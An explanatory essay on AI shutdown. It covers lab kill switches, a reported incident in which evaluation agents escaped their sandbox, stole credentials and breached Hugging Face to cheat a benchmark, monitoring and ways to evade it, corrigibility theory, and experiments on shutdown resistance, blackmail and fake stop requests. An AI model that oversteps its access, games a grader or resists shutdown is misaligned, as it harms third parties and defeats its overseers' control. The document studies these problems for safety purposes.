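An agent runs in more than one place. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that there is "no single plug to pull". One group of servers holds the weights and may be producing text for many sessions at once. When the model writes out an action, such as a command, separate software carries it out in a sandbox and returns the result. The sandbox may rely on services that other jobs share, and an agent that gets out of it may start programs on somebody else's computers.

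### Where staff can intervene

The smallest step is to end one agent's session. The agent loses any unsaved work. Other sessions continue, as does anything the agent has already started. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that installed a program on Hugging Face's servers to wait for further instructions. Ending that agent's session would not have removed the program.

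Staff can also revoke an agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. The agent keeps running but can reach fewer systems. Revoking a credential also disrupts any other work that uses it, and many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one. An agent may also find replacements. Days after OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By 19 July, agents could make their own administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services, because earlier agents had stolen the key the service used to approve credentials.

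Suspending an account stops all of a customer's sessions at once. This makes sense when a person is misusing the model, but it also ends that customer's legitimate work, and the person may come back under another name. A lab testing an unreleased model may have no customer account to suspend. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, and that also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim.

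A broader step is to stop inference for a particular model everywhere. The model then can't choose another action, but everyone using it for legitimate work also loses access. Ordinary programs that its agents have started can keep running because they don't need the model. Other models can also continue what it started. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

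Halting an RL run stops the training and the actions the model takes during it. The lab loses any progress since it last saved a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), and expensive hardware may sit idle. Tests of earlier checkpoints can continue. Halting a run doesn't undo what the model has already learned. In one of the runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face incident, the model tried to probe beyond its permitted environment more often as training went on, and some attempts earned rewards. To remove such behavior, a lab has to train it out or go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

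The last option is to quarantine the weights by moving them into restricted storage, so that nobody can restart the model without permission. Researchers lose the use of the model, but the lab keeps the evidence and can restore the model later. Quarantine works only on copies that the lab can find. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the model's family had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the break-in, it shut down one more checkpoint that had been in light use, the last copy it has reported. All of these copies were on systems OpenAI controlled.

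### The course of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach Artifactory, an internet-connected service that OpenAI hosted to supply them with software packages. The research model had already used the service in unintended ways during training.

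OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give the following chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left the first known message, asking other agents for a missing file | Did not notice |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
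| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
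| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the runs more than five hours later |
| 20 July | | Found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs |

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Most already had the right answers by then, but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

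#### Why nobody stopped it sooner

OpenAI had the means to stop the test well before the intrusion. It took the package service offline on 5 July, the same day it opened the incident. But at several earlier points, staff had part of the evidence and either did not pass it on or did not think it justified stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

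The team that noticed the message board in late May had seen the main problem six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know the board existed or understand its significance. But the on-call staff had connected the 27 June alert to a message board and an ExploitGym test, so at least two groups in the company knew about the board by early July.

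The decision on 27 June is partly excusable. A model's task in ExploitGym is to hack, so an agent scanning a network could look like a sign that the test was working. A responder's sense of what is abnormal is therefore unreliable during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors might have shown that the agents had left their assigned task, but the company was not running the monitors on these evaluations.

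The restart was at least as harmful as the failure to stop. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. These changes fixed a security fault but left the models' behavioral tendencies the same. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

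Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised them as ones the attacker had taken.

OpenAI was slow to stop the runs even after it had a clear alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine.

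### OpenAI's new procedure

OpenAI has since built a monitoring system with several stages. First, small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word that the model produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to more capable automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's available reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varies considerably between jobs.

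OpenAI first required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered any use with tools. OpenAI says that by November it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. Under these rules, monitors would have been running on the July evaluations.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

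On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders pause an activity unless they have a good reason to let it continue. Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, warned Hall that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they have all the facts. Pausing by default makes that decision easier because responders don't have to be sure that something is wrong.

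#### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

On-call responders can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI promised in August to set clearer rules, based on the severity of the incident, for who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. In its account, OpenAI does not name the people or positions that hold those powers.

Given what followed the 7 July restart, rules for restarting need to be clearer than rules for pausing. A mistaken restart puts the same model back in contact with any remaining weakness, while a mistaken pause usually wastes time and money. After the July incident, OpenAI began approving jobs to resume one at a time, subject to restrictions on networks, prompts and monitoring.

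#### Shutdown without a person

OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In August, it was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. By November, it had partly achieved its aim; 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

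A model in training reaching the live internet is a good case for an automatic stop because it should never happen, so software can act without judging the model's motives. Responses to deception or sabotage are harder to automate because the evidence is often ambiguous. The consequences of a mistaken stop also matter. A lab can usually resume a training run from a checkpoint, but automatically stopping a released model could cut off many customers at once.

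### What an hour allows

OpenAI's targets give a rough time budget:

total delay = time to notice + up to 30 minutes to alert + up to 30 minutes to decide + up to 35 seconds to stop

The last figure is OpenAI's limit for research jobs. The total is about an hour, counted from when the monitoring system detects something. In July, detection took much longer than the other steps. The two 30-minute limits are targets, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them.

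If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

During the intrusion, a response that took the full hour would have come too late to stop agents from sharing working credentials. A Hugging Face server first disclosed internal information to an agent at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, agents had posted the credentials on their message board. The response would still have helped, because the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server came more than 11 hours later. But staff would have had to stop every run with access to the board, since any agent there could use the credentials.

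An hour is therefore enough if the alarm goes off when an agent first leaves its sandbox, but may be too long if the agent is already inside another company's systems. OpenAI says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents first broke several rules on OpenAI's own network. However, OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews. If it tuned the current system in the same way, catching the July agents is weaker evidence that the system would catch agents that behave differently.

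### False alarms and quiet models

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, one session in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches it but also flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. This is why OpenAI checks suspicious cases in stages before it pages anyone. If a second stage dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept the real one, responders would see about one false alarm for each real one.

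Under the 30-minute rule, a false alarm can interrupt a run, because responders have to pause it when they can't settle the question. This puts pressure on them to settle it quickly. After enough false alarms, staff may assume the next one is false too. Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake when they dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. A lab can reduce the pressure by making pauses less disruptive, for instance by saving checkpoints often. It can also raise the threshold for an alert, but that increases the risk of missing a real problem.

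The opposite danger is that a model raises no alarm. The July agents' actions were easy to follow afterwards because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI's own tests found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol, so a monitor that works well on the July transcripts could do worse on Astra, which OpenAI now considers more dangerous.

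*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) raises the broader objection that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual motives, as research by Anthropic and others has shown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Activation classifiers offer some protection because they don't depend on what the model writes, and the investigators also see the model's actions. But if an early stage finds nothing suspicious, the more careful stages never examine the case.

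Agents might also get around the monitors. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

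### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI also stopped training twice in 2026 to repair its safeguards. These pauses were slower and broader than an emergency stop, and they suggest that a lab will give up training time when it decides a problem affects more than one run.

The first was the two-week halt to RL training that OpenAI announced on 18 August. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns. Work on customer products and some other research continued during the halt. The largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August, after the two weeks were over.

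The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had published its plan to prevent such escapes less than a month earlier.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own agents attack its training environment. It had already cut many of the environment's outside connections after July but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents gained limited internet access through flaws in "almost every one" of these services. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used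 compression tool, so it endangered other companies too.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference after fixing the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

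OpenAI's response in September was more convincing than the one in early July because it searched for other routes before restarting. In July, it had repaired one service and resumed testing within two days. But in September OpenAI still set the conditions for the restart and decided when it had met them, and it published the details three weeks later. It also reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding from the monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

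### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic has published more about how well its monitors catch sabotage than about how quickly staff respond. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched.

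These results are poor, but publishing them is useful. They come from an older model and from attacks designed to be hard to catch, so they don't give a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's newer classifier for cyber evaluations avoids the hour's delay when it recognises the behaviour, because it blocks the action before alerting a person.

OpenAI has published a time limit for its responders and a detailed chronology of a shutdown. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published an equivalent of either, so OpenAI's record looks worse partly because outsiders can see more of it.

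Jack Clark of Anthropic told the BBC in September that most major AI labs already have ways to "pull the plug" on their systems (Rai, *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*). This is well supported in a narrow sense, since OpenAI did stop its runs in July. But OpenAI took more than five hours after the final alert to begin stopping them, and another ten days to shut down the last checkpoint. In an emergency, a lab's ability to stop a system is limited by how well it can notice the problem and find every copy.

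Clark also asked whether an outside party could verify that a lab's kill switch works. An inspector could start a harmless job, order the lab to stop it and time the shutdown. That would fairly test OpenAI's 35-second figure. Testing the responders would be harder, because the inspector would have to stage an incident without warning them, preferably an ambiguous one like the alert of 27 June, and see whether they let the test continue.

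## Whether a model will accept being switched off

An inspector can time how quickly a lab stops a harmless job, but a capable model that learns of the shutdown order may behave differently. It might stop, carry on with its task, or interfere with the switch. Theorists studied this problem for years before any model could do much about its own shutdown. Most experiments on frontier models date from 2025 and 2026.

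### Why a goal is a reason to stay on

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line from its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, and it succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes. A 10% chance of being switched off on the way lowers its chance of success to 85.5%. Disabling the switch first would bring it back to 95%.

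The same reasoning applies to almost any objective that takes time to achieve. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would all benefit from pursuing some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for expecting models to resist shutdown is weaker than it seems. An agent can have several goals, and one might be to respect what people want, which would count against resisting. He adds that the shutdowns that matter most are those that would prevent a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin most goals an agent might have. Both points are sound, but whether a model accepts shutdown then depends on which goals it learns in training, and labs cannot reliably determine those from its weights.

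Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to answer this question with a theorem in 2023. They assumed that training fixes a model's behaviour only in the situations it has encountered, and that every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. For any set of goals under which shutting down is best in some new situation, there is an equally likely set that swaps the value of being off with the value of a state the model could keep returning to. Under the swapped goals, shutting down is no longer best, provided the model cares enough about the future. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the possible sets of goals favour shutdown.

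Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models carry lessons over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. He is right about the theorem, but it doesn't follow that models have learned to accept being switched off.

### Designs meant to remove the reason

#### Agents that don't learn from interruptions

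Interruptions during training can teach a model behavior its operators didn't intend. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel, while an operator presses a red button to stop it whenever it heads for a busy road. Because the robot loses rewards each time, it might learn to stay off the road or to keep the operator away from the button.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that would teach an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training make no difference to the behaviour it finally learns. Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods revise their estimates toward these targets:

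Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the operator forces the robot to stop, the next action it takes is a poor one, so Sarsa lowers the value of whatever led up to it. Q-learning uses the best available action even if the robot never took it, so the interruption doesn't distort the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only an easy modification. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility*, a 2017 wiki entry, describes the general idea as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

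This solves a real but narrow problem. A language model learns about off switches from its training text before anybody interrupts it, so it could follow the coffee robot's reasoning without ever having lost reward by being interrupted. Labs also tend to train language models on the actions the models actually take, which in this respect is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning.

#### Corrigibility and utility indifference

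Interruptibility is one part of corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues set out a fuller version in 2015, which Thorstad summarises in four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

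One obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the agent still prefers to keep running, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get itself switched off. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong described in a 2010 report, sets the reward to exactly what the agent expects to lose by shutting down. An agent that expects 10 units of value from continuing and none from shutdown would get a bonus of 10 for shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the problem as overriding a default, because an agent that associates being off with failing at its goal will otherwise resist shutdown.

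An indifferent agent has no reason to resist being switched off, but also no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch breaks and the agent would have to give up one unit of value to repair it, the agent leaves it broken and fails the third condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the 2015 results similarly, saying that the designer gets, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

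#### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot wants whatever is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

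A robot that decides alone acts if the expected value of U is positive and switches itself off otherwise. A robot that defers to a rational human gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, because the human blocks the bad cases. The two values are:

deciding alone: max(E[U], 0)

deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring to the human is never worth less than deciding alone. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then E[U] is 6 − 8 = −2, so a robot deciding alone does best to switch itself off and gets 0. If it defers, the human switches it off only when U is −20, and it gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains from having an off switch because it learns something from the human's choice that it didn't know.

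The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the robot performs only 90% of the good actions and still performs 10% of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, which is still more than 0.

But if the robot is certain that U is +10, it no longer has an incentive to defer to the same human. Deferring yields 9, because the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, while acting alone yields 10. With these payoffs, the robot does better to bypass the human once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good.

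*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The original paper had assumed bell-shaped beliefs and smooth error rates, which Wängberg and colleagues considered unrealistic for most purposes.

Sometimes a designer would want a robot to ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that wrongly believes it knows best will ignore its operators too. The design therefore depends on keeping the robot properly uncertain, because overconfidence would remove the protection of the off switch when people most need it.

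#### Thornley's theorem and a possible way round it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works with a stricter version of the problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In a 2024 paper, he proved that under a few fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, agents will often try to prevent or cause the press.

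Suppose an agent values the outcome it expects with the button unpressed at 10, and the outcome with it pressed at 4. If there is a 50% chance of a press, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Cutting that chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, so the agent will do so if it can. If it valued the pressed outcome more than the unpressed one, it would try to bring the press about. It has no reason to meddle only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally. Among other things, Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of meddling, not the act itself.

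Thorstad objects that nobody in this set-up has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something nasty from the pavement but prefers to drop it when told to. A request also carries information, as in the off-switch game, because people who urgently want a system off probably have a reason. An agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had defied a request, so Thornley's assumption about meddling would not hold for it. This is a good reply for an agent that already has such respect, but it doesn't help a designer who is unsure whether training has instilled it, and who therefore most needs a shutdown button.

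Thornley's own remedy is to give the agent preferences only between futures of equal length. It would then work hard in whatever time it has, without preferring more time to less.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, Thornley among them, trained agents this way in simple grid games and published the results in 2026. The agents collected coins and could take a step that delayed the end of the game. The researchers scored them for "neutrality", using this formula, where p is the probability of each possible length of game:

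neutrality = −Σ p × log₂(p)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0, and an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, the maximum. The trained agents scored close to 1 and still collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

Thorstad points out that a neutral agent can earn less than an ordinary one. If the short game offers one coin and the long one offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5 by choosing between them at random. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. A company that used such an agent for real work would have to accept that it might let a valuable job end early for no good reason.

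Others have proposed putting the stop command above every other objective. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies stop dangerous technologies, cites a proof that no ordinary scale of value can express this priority, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Perez also describes Vincent Conitzer's idea of making shutdown the agent's main goal. A system too weak to reach the off switch would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to break out of its confinement would turn itself off. The scheme protects people only if developers treat such a shutdown as a warning and stop building stronger systems.

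All these proofs assume an agent with a well-defined objective. Developers train today's models on text and rewarded tasks without writing down such an objective, so testers have to measure how a given model responds to being switched off.

### The Palisade experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

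According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The initial instructions gave the models a task to finish but didn't ask them to allow the shutdown, so they had no reason to treat it as anything but an obstacle.

When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. They then specified that the shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, but Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

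Perez reports a higher maximum. In more than 100,000 trials, some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. The placement of that instruction may be part of the reason. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved it from the user's message to the system prompt. A developer would expect the opposite, because the system prompt is supposed to outrank anything the user writes.

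#### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were confused about what to do. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by carrying on to the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder after learning this, so the result counts against a survival drive.

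The Palisade team's answer to the objection that its instructions were ambiguous is its tests with stricter wording. Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of runs after being told that shutdown came before the task, which ambiguity can't easily explain. The objection holds up well for GPT-5 and o3, because one plain sentence nearly ended their resistance. Thorstad adds that the study covered a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern.

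The experiments therefore give good evidence that some models put finishing a task ahead of being shut down, but only weak evidence that any model wanted to survive. The difference may not matter much to a company that relies on the model to obey, because in an emergency staff may not have time to find wording that makes it comply.

Tests that put models under more pressure have also produced dramatic results. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, and five of them used blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario included both the motive and the compromising information. Perez compares these figures with a 2026 benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. That rate also comes from a test, and nobody knows how often models resist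 shutdown in real use.

### Newer models and ordinary stop requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary interruptions. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut them off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 50 recordings from each source, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption.

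An outsider might fake a stop request, so the researchers let the model check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They counted the model as non-compliant if it delayed stopping, refused to stop or carried on with its task. Overall non-compliance rates were low, at 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers also ran the two programming sets with no signature to check. In a separate trial, they hid a false stop request 32 times for each model in files and data that the agent read while working. The correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

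| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

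When requests had no signature, the models that most readily obeyed genuine ones also tended to obey false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator, but almost anyone who could insert text into its input could stop it. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but none once it had a signature to check. A careful employee would treat an anonymous phone call with similar caution. The false requests all used one wording, so they don't show how the models would fare against a skilled attacker.

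Perez describes a real deployment in which an agent obeyed too easily. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

#### Why some models carried on

Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. A separate model sorted the reasons the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In other cases, agents put the task first or claimed to be nearly finished. When told to stop immediately because the budget was almost spent, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

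Not all of the non-compliant responses were defiant. In about 18% of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but picked the option to postpone. In about half of those on SWE-bench Verified, the model gave no reason.

Many agents never said that they were refusing. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from runs without a signature, the agent neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused, and most of these agents just kept working. A monitor that detects only refusals would miss these cases.

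Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol look far better here than Grok 4 and GPT-5 did in Palisade's first condition, but the tests are too different to prove that the models have improved. Palisade put the shutdown mechanism where the model could reach it. Biyani and colleagues only asked for a response, and blocked any commands the model gave. They also gave the models no chance to prevent a request from arriving, and no goals beyond the task.

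Four models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. If those tests were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, and if repeats of a session add nothing new, they might only rule out a rate above 6%. One advantage of the SWE-chat tests is that outside judges found them harder to recognise as tests than the other two sets.

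### Mythos 5 and the limits of telling a model to stop

In October 2026, Anthropic published evidence of harm done by Claude Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise that UK AISI ran between 25 and 28 July, with the model's safety filters off and internet access deliberately left on. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked an unrelated open-source software project and tried to deceive its maintainer, who turned it down twice. The run ended when its allotted time ran out.

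UK AISI cautioned that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had seen only a few such events under very specific conditions.

Anthropic had promised in September to examine the transcripts, and released its findings on 23 October. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the transcripts and changed what it knew. When restarted just before the attack, the model went ahead with it in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited its notes to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, rising to 5% when it was given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

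Anthropic concluded that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The company called this effect "momentum": after several steps, the model came to believe from its own progress notes that the plan was sound, and it discounted later signs of harm. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and says that its newer models are less likely to act so destructively. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of comparable replays.

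Warnings seemed less effective in UK AISI's parallel investigation. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that researchers told the model plainly that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and the rate of attacks did not fall. The two results may differ because Anthropic put its warning into the model's own notes before the attack, but the public accounts don't confirm this. In both investigations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

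The published figures concern warnings and evidence of harm rather than shutdown orders, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 would have ignored a verified order to shut down. They are still relevant to the off-switch game, in which the robot defers because it treats the human's signal as information about what is good. Mythos 5 received such information and explained it away. A model that can always find a reason to discount a warning behaves much like a robot that is already certain what is good and so has no reason to defer.

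The ShutdownMod results only partly fit the idea of momentum. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked in the middle and then fell.

### A switch the model cannot reach

A time limit ended the most serious Mythos 5 run without the model's agreement. Perez explains that such a stop is possible because the program that carries out a model's commands is conventional software. Staff can halt it or revoke its credentials regardless of what the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

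An external stop also avoids the trade-off in the ShutdownMod table. If the order to stop never passes through the text the model reads, the model can't misread it as a trick, and an outsider can't forge it by hiding a sentence in a file. Staff would still need to prove their identity to the control system, but there are well-established ways to check a password or a key.

Whether a model can tamper with its kill switch depends on its capabilities. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July, and they could have tampered with a switch that relied on that cluster. A lab therefore has to red-team the switch with models at least as capable as the ones it is meant to stop, and repeat the tests as those models improve.

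Even when a lab has external controls, it helps if the model is willing to stop, because it can first finish writing a file, hand over its notes or leave a machine in a safe state. A sudden cut-off may leave a job half done. A lab that gets good results from training for compliance still needs external controls for the cases its tests missed.

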